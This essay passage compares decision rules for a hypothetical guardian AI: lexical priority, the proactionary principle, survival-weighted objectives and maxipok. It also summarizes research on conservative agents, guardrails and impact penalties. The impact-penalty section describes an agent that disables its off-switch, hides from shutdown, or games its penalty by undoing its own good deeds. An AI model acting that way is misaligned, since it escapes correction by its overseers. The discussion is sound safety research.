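The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches turned this comparison into a formal rule in 2021. As Stefánsson explains, it gives each outcome two separate scores. The first, u₁, is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The second, u₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. The guardian calculates the expected value of each score, and chooses option B over option A if

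- EU₁(B) > EU₁(A), or
- EU₁(B) = EU₁(A) and EU₂(B) > EU₂(A).

The expected value of the first score is minus the probability of catastrophe, so the guardian picks whichever option is least likely to end in catastrophe and considers ordinary benefits only to break a tie. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. If releasing the malaria vaccine carries a two-in-a-million chance of extinction and refusing it carries a one-in-a-million chance, the guardian refuses. If the vaccine instead lowered the chance of extinction to 0.9 in a million, the guardian would have to release it, even if doing so cost everyone half their income.

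This rule handles Manson's rival catastrophes because the guardian compares their probabilities and doesn't have to avoid both. It also works better than treating harm as infinite, which makes a small chance of ruin count the same as a large one. Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, extend the rule to dividing a budget among several possible catastrophes. The guardian minimizes the expected number of catastrophes when several can happen, but minimizes the probability of a catastrophe that would end everything.

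The rule satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility theory except continuity, which implies that any outcome, however bad, is worth risking for something better if its probability is low enough. Most people seem to accept this, since they drive to the shops despite a tiny chance of dying on the way. Peterson's theorem relied on a similar condition, so giving up continuity also avoids his contradiction.

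Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that no benefit could ever outweigh even a tiny increase in the chance of catastrophe. Bartha and DesRoches defend the rule mainly as an accurate model of how people reason when they take precautions. They also argue that when probabilities are vague and the stakes are high, the need to act can justify a simple rule. Stefánsson accepts that such a rule may sometimes do better in practice than calculating expected value, but his 2024 paper raises a problem that remains even then.

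In 2008, before the first test run of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, the biochemist Otto Rössler warned that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The laboratory's safety review found no danger, and courts dismissed attempts to stop the project. Stefánsson thinks the laboratory was right to go ahead, but that nobody could be absolutely certain Rössler was wrong. If his warning raised the probability of disaster even slightly, the lexical rule required the laboratory to abandon the experiment, however much physicists might learn from it.

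The obvious remedy, ignoring negligible risks, would let a tiny change in the estimated risk reverse the guardian's decision. Suppose the guardian disregards any chance of extinction of up to one in a billion, and Rössler's warning leaves its estimate just below that, so the benefits of the experiment still justify it. If a second professor then agrees with Rössler and the estimate rises just above the threshold, no benefit could justify the experiment.

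To avoid this jump, the designers could make the threshold vague, so that a tiny increase never turns a negligible risk into a serious one. Stefánsson shows that the guardian's preferences may then be circular. Suppose it receives a series of offers, each of which makes the world a little richer and extinction a tiny bit more likely. The guardian prefers each offer to the one before, because each step adds too little risk to matter. After enough steps the risk is clearly serious, so it prefers the first offer to the last. It has no stable choice, and someone who controlled the order of the offers could lead it to almost any outcome. If the guardian instead refuses to choose whenever it is unclear whether a risk is negligible, it is paralysed again.

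The threshold for catastrophe causes the same trouble when harms come in degrees. If a pandemic counts as a catastrophe once a certain number of patients need intensive care, one more patient in a forecast can determine whether any economic benefit could justify avoiding a lockdown. Extinction largely avoids this version of the problem because humanity either survives or doesn't. This is a good reason to define catastrophe narrowly for a guardian, though a definition limited to extinction would leave out disasters that kill billions but not everyone.

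A threshold can also fail when the guardian judges proposals one at a time, as Stefánsson showed in 2018. Suppose a guardian ignores any risk of catastrophe below one in a thousand, and ten new chemicals each carry a risk of one in two thousand. It permits each chemical, but together they carry a risk of about one in two hundred, even if they don't interact, and the guardian would have rejected them as a package. Stefánsson concludes that a planner who used such a rule would have to evaluate together every policy she will ever consider, which nobody can do. A guardian AI could keep a perfect record of the risks it had approved, but it could not know what people would propose next. If the first few proposals brought the total risk up to the threshold, it would have to reject every risky proposal that came later, including a better vaccine.

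## The proactionary principle

The proactionary principle leaves people free to innovate unless somebody justifies a restriction, whereas each rule so far gives a guardian AI a reason to hold an activity back. The good that a restriction would prevent counts against it. Nobody knows how likely the contagious malaria vaccine is to cause a pandemic. The strong precautionary principle blocks the vaccine because of that uncertainty, but a guardian following the proactionary principle would probably release it.

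### From a summit to ten principles

In *The Proactionary Principle*, a draft for public comment, More traces the idea to the Vital Progress Summit, which his Extropy Institute held in 2004. In *Knowing and acting*, the philosophers Holbrook and Briggle (2013) summarize "extropy", which the institute promoted, as the belief that the best society frees people to think rationally and to overcome the limits of their biology, culture and environment. Natasha Vita-More chaired the summit, and the keynote participants included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the journalist Ronald Bailey. Discussing the precautionary principle persuaded the participants that the world needed an alternative.

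More shares some of Sunstein's complaints about precaution, such as that its supporters overlook the harm regulation does. He also objects on the basis of the common law, which makes people liable for the injuries they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. He compares the precautionary principle to a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops someone from acting before a trial, except that no court issues it and nobody takes responsibility if it does harm.

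More revised the text twice in 2005. The introduction to version 1.2 of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), dated 29 July, gives the number of component principles as nine, but the text lists ten. In November, More asked a mailing list for comments on an "almost-final" text, which also has ten (*The Proactionary Principle*, 2005).

| | 2004 draft | July 2005 | November 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 7 | 10 | 10 |
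| Who has responsibilities | People who propose restrictions | Also people who develop and deploy technologies | The same as in July |
| Known threats before hypothetical ones | A separate part | A separate part, called triage | One item in a list of priorities |
| Revisiting decisions | Not mentioned | A trigger for review | A trigger for review |
| Differences in people's values | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | People make their own trade-offs "whenever feasible" |

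The revisions made the principle less one-sided. The draft opens with what to do when somebody proposes a restriction, while the later versions also give duties to people who want to build something. The burden of proof and the conditions for considering a restriction stayed the same.

### How the parts work together

The proactionary principle places the burden of proof on those who propose restrictive measures, because More regards the freedom to innovate as valuable in itself. If nobody produces any evidence, the activity goes ahead. In the earlier set of 100 hypothetical proposals, the principle permits 95, compared with 15 under the strong precautionary principle.

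A decision maker must also estimate what people lose if they give up a technology. A post on the economics site Econlib (2007) says that More's whole discussion rests on opportunity cost, the value of what people forgo when they choose something else. More (2006) adds that decision makers should ask what people would do instead, since the substitute might be worse, and should look for second-, third- and fourth-order effects. A German official following this advice in 2011 would at least have had to consider the coal plants. More admits that nobody can foresee all the benefits of a technology, so the estimate of lost opportunities will always be incomplete.

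Another part requires equal treatment of natural and technological risks. More points out that a chemical has the same effects whether a plant or a factory made it. He cites the biochemist Bruce Ames, who found that almost all human exposure to dangerous chemicals is to natural ones. More also notes that some natural fertilizers cause harmful run-off that engineered crops can reduce.

Treating natural and technological dangers equally fits badly with the triage rule, which puts known and proven threats before hypothetical ones. Malaria has killed people for thousands of years, so it is a known threat. The danger that a new vaccine will mutate is hypothetical, as are the worst dangers of almost any new technology before anyone has used it. A guardian that followed both rules would still tend to take natural dangers more seriously than technological ones, which reverses the bias that More complained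 about.

The trigger for review prompts decision makers to reconsider a decision after enough time for conditions to have changed significantly. This is useful for a ban, since a guardian that forbids a new pesticide might find ten years later that better tests exist. Reviewing a permission is useful only if somebody can still withdraw the product, which would not be possible with the contagious vaccine.

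### The probability gate

Much of this resembles cost-benefit analysis, since More wants measures that are proportionate to the probability and size of the harm and have the highest payoff relative to their costs. But under the part on proportionality, decision makers may consider restrictions only when the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity," a condition that ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't contain.

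In a plain cost-benefit analysis, a guardian blocks an activity if p × L is greater than B, where p is the probability of a harm, L is its size and B is the benefit of going ahead. Under More's condition, p and L must each be significant before the guardian considers blocking anything. More doesn't specify how probable a harm must be to count as significant, so a designer would have to choose a threshold. The following example uses 1 in 1,000.

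| | Pesticide | Microbe that cleans drinking water |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Deaths in a disaster | 5,000 | 8 billion |
| Expected deaths | 500 | 80,000 |
| Lives the activity saves | 300 | 10,000 |
| Decision by expected value | Block | Block |
| Decision by the proactionary rule | Consider restrictions | Permit |

The guardian would scrutinize the pesticide, which causes a net loss of 200 lives, and permit the microbe, which causes a net loss of 70,000. Even if it knew the second figure, the rule would give it no reason to use it. Two other provisions might have helped, but they apply only once the guardian is already considering what to do about a harm. More's discount for harms people can adapt to would not cover extinction, and irreversible harms have priority over temporary ones.

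A lower threshold would correct this example but not the rule, because the right threshold depends on what is at stake. The microbe is worth releasing only if its chance of killing everyone is below 1 in 800,000. If it saved 100 lives instead of 10,000, the chance would have to be below 1 in 80 million. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) states the general point as a safety rule that applies in fields from aviation to zoo-keeping. The more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price wrote the piece because he thought even well-qualified commentators on AI had neglected this rule.

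More's reason for the gate is that money and attention are limited, and a regulator that investigated every imaginable disaster would have little left for the diseases that are killing people now. The gate would also let a guardian dismiss Rössler's black hole without claiming absolute certainty, which avoids the problem that lexical priority had with the Large Hadron Collider.

A sympathetic reader could take "significant" as relative to the size of the harm. One chance in 100,000 would then be significant for extinction but not for a sprained ankle, and More's general remark about probability and magnitude supports this reading. But the sentence sets two separate tests, and a machine needs a rule for which reading to apply. If the threshold fell in exact proportion to the size of the harm, it would have no separate effect, and the guardian would again just compare p × L with B.

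### Kelly's testing in use

The technology writer Kevin Kelly cut More's ten parts to five and focused mainly on how people learn what a technology does. In The Technium's *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, he argues that early tests reveal only direct effects, while the worst problems usually come from indirect effects that appear once many people use a technology. The first car makers worried about exploding engines and failing brakes, but they could not have discovered traffic jams, long commutes or the accumulated pollution from millions of cars by testing one.

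Kelly therefore thinks that people should try a new idea immediately and keep testing it for as long as anyone uses it. His five rules are:

- anticipate effects by every available method, from controlled experiments to science fiction;
- assess the technology continuously, including its effects on especially vulnerable groups;
- rank the risks, put proven threats first and include natural risks and the risks of doing nothing;
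- compensate people quickly when something goes wrong, in proportion to the actual damage;
- find a harmful technology a better use, and don't prohibit it.

DDT is his example of the last rule. He would stop farmers from spraying it over crops and use it inside houses against malaria instead.

Kelly also denies that anyone can prove a technology safe, because its users and surroundings keep changing. Aspirin is the same chemical as it was a hundred years ago, but people now live longer and take it with other drugs. A guardian that followed Kelly's model could therefore never give final approval, and would have to monitor every permitted technology indefinitely. This again requires the surveillance that Goertzel's nanny has.

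The car also shows how much harm this kind of testing can do. People learned the dangers of exhaust fumes and high-speed crashes from the illnesses and deaths they caused. Humanity could survive those harms and respond with seat belts and cleaner engines, so the example favours testing in use for harms of about that size.

Kelly's argument against bans is weaker for a guardian AI than for a government. He reviewed past prohibitions and found that most only delayed a technology or moved it to another place or use. Bans on genetically modified food, for example, sent the crops to other continents. A ban by a guardian with worldwide authority would apply everywhere, so the technology could not move to another place.

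### Fuller's welfare state for risk-takers

The sociologist Steve Fuller gave the principle a political programme. According to Holbrook and Briggle, he argued in 2012 that the divide between precautionary and proactionary politics would replace the one between right and left. In his account, precautionary policy makers try to prevent the worst outcomes, while proactionary ones pursue the best available opportunities.

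Holbrook and Briggle note that decision theorists call these strategies maximin and maximax. Maximax picks the option with the best possible outcome and, like maximin, ignores probabilities. A guardian that followed it would release the malaria vaccine even if a pandemic were almost certain, because the best possible result is a world without malaria. More's rule is much milder, since it allows restrictions when a serious harm is likely enough.

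Fuller also proposed a "proactionary welfare state" that would reward citizens who take risks and protect people from the bad consequences. He wanted the state in charge partly so that companies that mainly seek profit would not control risk-taking. Under his principle the public insures everyone, whereas More's uses liability to make the people who caused an injury pay for it.

One beneficiary would be what Fuller calls the moral entrepreneur, who turns a crisis, often one she caused, into a chance to learn something new. Fuller calls this the art of "recycling evil into good". This approach assumes that losers can later become winners, which is false of people who died in the crisis.

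Fuller later wrote a book about the principle with Veronika Lipinska, *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). The title suggests a duty to take risks rather than just a freedom to take them. If people are free to join a trial of a life-extending drug, a guardian AI only has to let them. If they have a duty to join, the guardian might have to press them, and the compensation scheme would then have to cover people who never wanted to take part. Holbrook and Briggle suspect that Fuller uses an outrageous tone deliberately to start an argument, so his welfare state may be a poor source of instructions for a machine.

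### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Trial and error works only if someone survives to apply the lesson. A worldwide catastrophe may leave no survivors, in which case Kelly's continuous assessment could not continue.

Bailey, who had taken part in the 2004 summit, defends trial and error in an essay on human enhancement. He argues that even the smartest people can't predict how technologies will turn out. In 1960 the laser's inventor described it as an invention looking for a job, and by 2005 lasers were cutting metal and reshaping corneas. He expects technologies that slow ageing to develop in small steps, giving people many chances to correct course. This argument works well for a drug that one patient takes at a time, but it fails for a technology whose first full-scale use reaches everyone, as the contagious vaccine's might.

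More's principle relies on compensation and repair where possible, but a court cannot compensate anyone for extinction. Making companies pay earlier could help fix this. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil proposes changing tort law, which covers civil claims for injuries, so that people could sue AI companies for disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". If the awards were large enough, companies would bear some of the cost of extinction before it happened.

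Lawsuits can change how companies behave if, for example, ten serious accidents are likely before one that is fatal to humanity. If the fatal accident comes first, no one will be left to sue, hear the case or pay damages.

### Risks that other people choose

Liability also leaves out people who never agreed to a risk and would not have accepted it for any payment. Holbrook and Briggle discuss the history of hydraulic fracturing, in which drillers force fluid into rock to release oil and gas. In 1947 engineers pumped 1,000 gallons of thickened gasoline into a gas well in Kansas, with unimpressive results. They kept experimenting, and in 1949 they treated 332 wells, raising average production by 75 per cent. By 2010 the industry had carried out 2.5 million treatments worldwide.

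This learning by doing taught the engineers how to get more out of a well. What the chemicals might do to groundwater was a separate question, and it affected people who had no part in the experiment. Holbrook and Briggle observe that the companies that profited from the extra production don't bear the full burden of the contamination.

More's text requires decision makers to take account of everyone an activity could affect and to keep the process open to them, and the November version lets people make their own trade-offs where that is feasible. Bailey applies the same idea to medicine. In a pluralistic society, Christian Scientists could refuse most biotechnology, Roman Catholics could refuse treatments made from embryonic stem cells, and others could use everything on offer. This works as long as the person who chooses the treatment also bears the risk. But nobody can refuse a vaccine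 that spreads through the air, and someone who drinks from a well can't opt out of what enters the groundwater.

Holbrook and Briggle would replace the burden of proof with a "burden of risk". The parties would discuss who should pay to find out how dangerous an activity is, who should bear which possible harms, and who should reduce the harm and how. A guardian could turn the results into conditions of approval, for instance by requiring a drilling company to test the groundwater and clean up any contamination. Such conditions are fairer than an unconditional permission, but they aren't much help with extinction, because everyone bears the risk.

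### How much to know before acting

Holbrook and Briggle doubt that the two principles are opposites. They place them on a single scale of how much people should know before they act. At one end, a caricature of proaction requires no knowledge, and at the other, a caricature of precaution requires complete knowledge. Neither extreme has serious supporters. Max More wants some evidence before people act, and European officials who apply the precautionary principle accept some uncertainty.

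The remaining difference is timing. Precautionary policy relies on science mainly before a decision, to find out what might go wrong, while proactionary policy relies on it mainly afterwards, to see what has gone wrong. More wrote that people should let a thousand flowers bloom and then inspect them for signs of infestation. Holbrook and Briggle extend the metaphor to precaution, which they compare to inspecting the seeds before sowing.

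They also reject the idea, which they find in both More and Fuller, that the precautionary principle is about avoiding risk. They think its purpose is to turn uncertainty into risk before anyone acts, so that people know roughly what the odds are. Both camps agree that scientists should do this but disagree about when, at whose expense, and how much evidence is enough.

This account fits technologies whose dangers become clear gradually, such as a drug tested first in animals, then in a few volunteers, then in a large trial. It fits the contagious vaccine less well, because the most important evidence comes only from a worldwide release. In such cases there is no middle position, and a guardian has to either release the vaccine without that evidence or do without the vaccine.

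Holbrook and Briggle also conclude that treating either principle as a decision procedure is a category mistake, because the principles guide judgement and cannot replace it. This is awkward for a guardian AI that would use them as decision rules. An environmentalist might fear pollution most and a venture capitalist a poor return, so both could appeal to precaution and reach opposite conclusions about drilling. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is precautionary about hydraulic fracturing and proactionary about solar and wind power. Holbrook and Briggle suggest that a cynic could see the principles as masks for decisions people have already made on other grounds.

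Holbrook and Briggle would settle cases one at a time, with supporters and opponents taking part. Human institutions can work this way, but a guardian's judgements would still come from its program, and it would need a default for disputes that discussion did not resolve. Holbrook and Briggle are right that the two principles can lead to similar policies when the evidence is good, but with poor evidence the choice of default still makes the difference between 15 permissions and 95.

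### More on artificial intelligence

More applied his approach to AI in a 2023 essay, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. The futurist Wood (2023) criticized it in *The rise of AI*, and More replied in the comments. Their exchange is relevant to the probability gate because they disagreed about how to estimate the probability.

More's essay quoted Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions that supposedly must all hold before AI could cause a catastrophe. The AI must have real intelligence, be agentic, be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and be deceptive. If each condition has a probability of one half and they are independent, the chance that all eight hold is 1 in 256, or about 0.4 per cent.

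Wood objected that AI could lead to catastrophe in many ways. Somebody might configure it badly or hack it, it might meet conditions its makers hadn't foreseen, or it might interact with other AIs in unexpected ways. Six independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 3 per cent chance, give a combined chance of about 17 per cent. If a guardian counted anything above 1 per cent as significant, it could consider restricting AI on the second calculation but not on the first.

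Multiplying the separate probabilities of the eight conditions is also likely to give too low a figure, because the conditions probably aren't independent. An AI that improves itself and deceives people, for example, is more likely to escape control.

More had been uneasy about multiplying, and said he had ended up listing obstacles to disaster without multiplying them. He still thought the approach mostly suited the scenario of AI doom, but conceded that adding makes sense for the full range of AI risks.

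He conceded less on regulation. Wood had proposed letting people learn from local failures while treating the risk of global ruin differently, much as Taleb and colleagues do. More answered that he had never opposed caution. His essay proposed holding the creators and users of AI accountable through existing liability law, product recalls and insurance. He opposed a central department of AI because he thinks regulators' incentives and the influence of industry make such agencies harmful, and he named the American nuclear regulator as a classic example. In 2006 he had recommended the proactionary principle to regulatory agencies, if there had to be any. A guardian AI would centralize regulation even more than the department he opposed.

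More published two essays on the singularity in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, in 2025. In January 2026 he debated AI online with Vita-More, the researcher Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The debate's announcement, *AI and Human Change*, presented More as the advocate of the proactionary principle and Yudkowsky as the advocate of a global halt. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer sides openly with the transhumanists, More stressed the risk of not using artificial general intelligence. He argued that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that such an AI could help to prevent it.

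The argument counts lost opportunities, as the principle requires, and More's priorities strengthen it, because ageing is an immediate and proven threat while extinction by AI is neither. Its strength depends on the numbers. Ageing is commonly said to kill about 100,000 people a day, or 36.5 million a year. Even if advanced AI were certain to end all these deaths at once, delaying it by a year would save more of the people now alive than would die of ageing in that year, provided the delay lowered the chance of extinction by about half a percentage point. Counting future generations would make the necessary reduction much smaller. But a guardian that followed More's rule could make this comparison only after someone had shown that the chance of extinction was significant.

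## Which rule a survival-weighted objective follows

A guardian with a survival-weighted objective takes the risk of extinction into account in every decision, even if nobody has shown that the risk is significant. But designers can define the extra weight on survival mathematically in several ways, and the resulting guardians may behave very differently.

Comparing them requires a measure of the goods that compete with survival. One candidate is human power, meaning how many different goals a person could reliably reach, which Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of goals. Imagine a guardian that has to choose one of four options for the coming century, with these invented figures:

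| Option | Human power if people survive | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 100 | 0.05% |
| Release a microbe that makes cheap fuel | 103 | 0.25% |
| Release a microbe that makes perfume | 100.01 | 0.09% |
| Impose a worldwide curfew | 90 | 0.04% |

The fuel microbe would let people reach eight times as many goals as they can now, while the curfew would let them reach about a thousandth as many. Refusing everything would still leave some risk of a natural pandemic.

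### A fixed penalty on extinction

The simplest method is to give extinction a large negative score, such as −1,000, and score every other future by its human power. If we ignore the small risk of extinction that exists anyway, refusing to release the fuel microbe scores 100. If the microbe adds a probability p of extinction, releasing it has an expected score of (1 − p) × 103 − p × 1,000. This is more than 100 when p is below 3/1,103, or about 0.27 per cent. If extinction scores −10,000, the limit is 3/10,103, or about 0.03 per cent.

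The fuel microbe adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, so the guardian releases it at the lower penalty and refuses it at the higher one. The guardian is maximizing expected value, and the penalty sets how much extinction risk it accepts for more power. At a penalty of 1,000, it would accept a little under 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk for one extra bit. It has no probability threshold like the one More proposed, so it would not ignore a tiny chance of killing everyone.

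But the risk it accepts grows with the promised gain. A gain of 100 bits would justify a risk of 8.3 per cent, and a gain of 1,100 bits would justify a risk of one half. Most people would refuse such gambles. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article about how best to improve the long-term future, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely. It reports finding no future good enough to justify giving that up for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction. Designers could respect this intuition by capping the score. If no future can score more than 200, no promised gain can justify a risk above 8.3 per cent.

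The cap also limits the total risk the guardian accepts over a series of approvals. Without it, the guardian could approve 100 technologies, each adding 3 bits at a 0.2 per cent risk of extinction. Every approval would raise the expected score, but the total risk would be 18 per cent. With the cap, the guardian would stop after 33 approvals, at a total risk of about 6 per cent.

### A limit on the probability

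With a chance constraint, the guardian first discards every option whose probability of extinction is above a limit. It then chooses the remaining option that gives people the most power. If the limit is 0.1 per cent, it discards the fuel microbe and releases the perfume microbe, because people's power is 100.01 with the perfume microbe and 100 without it.

This result is odd, because the perfume adds 0.04 percentage points of extinction risk for almost no benefit. A guardian with a penalty of 1,000 would accept less than a thousandth of a percentage point for so small a gain. Under a chance constraint, the guardian ignores risk below the limit and rejects any option above it, whatever the benefit. Below the limit, it is therefore even more permissive than More, while above the limit it follows something like the catastrophic precautionary principle.

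The limit can also rule out every option, for example if a new virus raised the risk of each one above 0.1 per cent. The designers would then need another rule for emergencies. The obvious choice is to take the least dangerous option, as a guardian with lexical priority always does.

### Survival first

A guardian that gives survival lexical priority applies the rule of Bartha and DesRoches to extinction alone, so it would impose the curfew. The curfew lowers the risk of extinction by only one chance in 10,000, but under this rule no loss to people can outweigh that reduction.

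A large enough fixed penalty leads to the same choice. At 1,000 the guardian releases the fuel microbe, at 10,000 it refuses everything, and above roughly 100,000 it imposes the curfew. A designer who kept raising the penalty as a precaution could end up with lexical priority without intending to.

Nick Bostrom proposed the best-known rule of this kind, which he calls "maxipok". Forethought describes it as the rule that people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is an event that prematurely ends the intelligent life that began on Earth, or that permanently destroys most of what such life could have achieved. A stable global tyranny would count, and so would a takeover by an AI that kept humans much as people keep giant pandas. Maxipok therefore protects more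 than survival, and the curfew, if permanent, might itself count as an existential catastrophe.

Forethought argues that maxipok still leaves out too much. In its example, small terrorist groups can make weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but authoritarian control and a loss of cultural and moral diversity would make the future 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. If surviving without the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it. Maxipok recommends the government because it counts the gain of 1 from avoiding extinction but not the loss of 5 in quality.

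Maxipok would be right if every likely future were either excellent or nearly worthless, because then only the odds between the two would matter. Forethought examines three reasons for believing this and finds them all inadequate. First, surviving societies might all converge on nearly the best form. Second, value might have a ceiling that most decent futures come close to. Third, the best uses of resources might be so much better than the rest that any future without them counts for little. Forethought points out, for example, that convergence could fail because a dictator with permanent power might learn what is morally valuable and not care.

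Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, and he wrote that the idea of existential risk becomes less useful when likely futures vary continuously in value. These caveats are a fair defence of maxipok as advice to people, who can set a rule of thumb aside when it gives an absurd answer, but a poor defence of it as a machine's objective, because the machine has no other standard for judging an answer absurd.

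### Planning for the worst case

Worst-case planning applies maximin to the same scores. Each of the four options could end in extinction, so each has a worst score of −1,000 and they all tie. Raising the penalty to 10,000 lowers all four worst scores to −10,000, so they still tie. Once every option carries some risk of extinction, extra weight on survival doesn't change the rule's choices, even though it sounds like the most protective of the four rules.

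Maximin then makes every option equally acceptable, including the most dangerous one, whereas Sunstein's strong principle forbids every option. The guardian's choice therefore depends entirely on how it breaks the tie. If it chooses the option that gives humans the most power, it releases the fuel microbe and ignores the risk of extinction. If it chooses the option with the lowest probability of the worst outcome, it is back to lexical priority and imposes the curfew.

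### Defaults and evidence

None of these objectives includes a default of inaction. Refusing everything is one option among others, and the guardian might instead choose a curfew that nobody proposed. Nobody has the burden of proof either. A precautionary or proactionary rule specifies what happens when nobody produces evidence, while a guardian that calculates probabilities uses the estimate it already has.

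That first estimate then determines who has the burden of proof. Suppose the contagious malaria vaccine would add 3 bits of human power and the penalty for extinction is 1,000, so that the highest acceptable risk is again 0.27 per cent. A guardian that assumes a 1 per cent risk for any self-spreading organism refuses the vaccine until its makers bring the estimate down to that limit. One that assumes 0.01 per cent releases it unless objectors can raise the estimate more than 27-fold. Neither guardian has any evidence about this vaccine, and because they have the same objective, someone who inspected only the objective would not find the difference between them.

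AI researchers have proposed designs that give an optimizer something closer to a default. Some make it treat its models of the world as possibly wrong, and others penalize it for changing things.

### Agents that distrust their models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that holds many rival models of the world and gives each a weight according to how well it fits past observations. The agent works as follows:

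1. It takes the most probable models, one after another, until together they account for a fixed share of its belief, such as 95 per cent.
2. It calculates the expected reward of each plan under each of these models and keeps the lowest figure.
3. It chooses the plan whose lowest figure is highest.
4. It hands the decision to a mentor, who may be a human, if the lowest figure for every plan is zero. It may also do so if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

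The agent looks for the worst plausible model rather than the worst conceivable outcome, which avoids some ties. If a tie at zero remains, the fourth step provides a default.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. Their proof uses a copy of the true model that is identical until the event occurs, then gives zero reward for ever. No observation before the event can distinguish the copy from the original. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the copy among its plausible models, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent will prefer another plan or ask the mentor. The result holds even if the designers cannot describe the event they fear.

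The agent must be very pessimistic. The proof limits the chance that it ever causes the event first to (1 − β)/w, where β is the share of its belief it takes into account and w is its initial weight on the imagined copy. If w is one in a million, a limit of 1 per cent requires the agent to ignore no more than a hundred-millionth of its belief. Cohen and Hutter note that a long apprenticeship under the mentor could ease this problem by raising the weight of the true model.

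The theorem also applies to welcome events. Malaria has never been eradicated worldwide either, so a sufficiently pessimistic guardian would probably leave eradication to a human. This is stricter than the strong precautionary principle, because the vaccine's makers cannot satisfy the agent with evidence. Until somebody releases the vaccine, every observation fits the imagined disaster as well as it fits the truth.

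The agent can improve on its mentor's choices. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice the reward of tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time because it has seen what both actions lead to. Over time it does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. Nobody can build the general version, however, because the calculations are tractable only when the set of models is very simple. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments by Gaskett, who found that a more extreme form of planning for the worst did more harm than good.

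Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply a similar idea to a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions. They compare the guardrail's theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the correct member sees. Listening to the most alarmed member would give a safe upper bound on the risk, but that member may be much less credible than the others. In the simpler version of the proposal, the guardrail multiplies each theory's plausibility by the probability of harm it predicts and relies on the theory with the highest product.

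An invented example shows the effect:

| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Moderate | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Alarming | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |

The weighted average is about 1.8 per cent, so a guardrail with a 5 per cent limit would allow the action if it used the average. The cautious version uses the alarming theory's 30 per cent and blocks it. If evidence cut the plausibility of the alarming theory to 0.1 per cent, its product would fall to 0.03 per cent, and the cautious version would then use the moderate theory's 1 per cent and allow the action.

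This amounts to a chance constraint with a burden of proof, since an action stays blocked until evidence discredits the theories that predict disaster. It improves on Cohen and Hutter's agent in one respect, because the makers of a vaccine could sometimes meet the burden. But the bound holds only once the system has enough data, and only if the true theory was among its candidates from the start. Both conditions are hardest to meet for a technology nobody has used. Bengio and colleagues also leave to future work how the system would get information about harm.

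### Penalties for departing from a baseline

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a method called attainable utility preservation. The designers give the agent its main goal and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Before acting, the agent estimates how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal after the action and how well it could do so after doing nothing. It adds up the differences, divides them by a scaling factor, multiplies the result by a weight λ, and subtracts it from the reward:

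reward for the action − λ × (total change in ability ÷ scale)

The agent receives no penalty for doing nothing, so it defaults to inaction. It tends to avoid breaking a vase, even if its designers never listed vases as things to protect, because a broken vase would change how well it could pursue every goal that involves vases.

If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent is penalized even for changes it did not cause, such as the moving hands of a clock. If the baseline is the world as it would have been had the agent never acted, the agent may rescue a vase from disposal, collect the reward and then throw the vase away to cancel the penalty. Turner and colleagues therefore compare acting with not acting at each step, starting from the current state. They penalize gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise an agent about to be shut down could hide from its operators without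 penalty, because escaping shutdown preserves its abilities.

They tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal without side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. Five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough for the agent to avoid that side effect. When λ was too small, side effects returned, and when it was above 1, the agent never reached the goal. The simplest version also failed a test in which it should have left its off-switch alone. It looked only one step ahead, and the shutdown would have come later, so disabling the switch seemed to change very little.

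For a guardian AI, the meaning of "doing nothing" determines which principle the penalty resembles. If a laboratory needs the guardian's approval, doing nothing leaves the vaccine unreleased, so the penalty favours refusal and leans toward precaution. If the laboratory can go ahead unless the guardian steps in, doing nothing lets the vaccine out, so the same penalty discourages blocking it and leans toward proaction. As Heitzig and Potham point out, the penalty also measures what the AI could do, not what people could do, so the AI might incur only a small penalty for a change that left people helpless.

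*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting λ while the system runs, which gives a guarantee about how often undesirable outcomes happen in the long run. A penalty then works much like a chance constraint. This guarantee is useful for mistakes an AI can repeat, such as deleting the wrong files, but it means little for extinction, which can happen only once.

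### How far ahead the guardian looks

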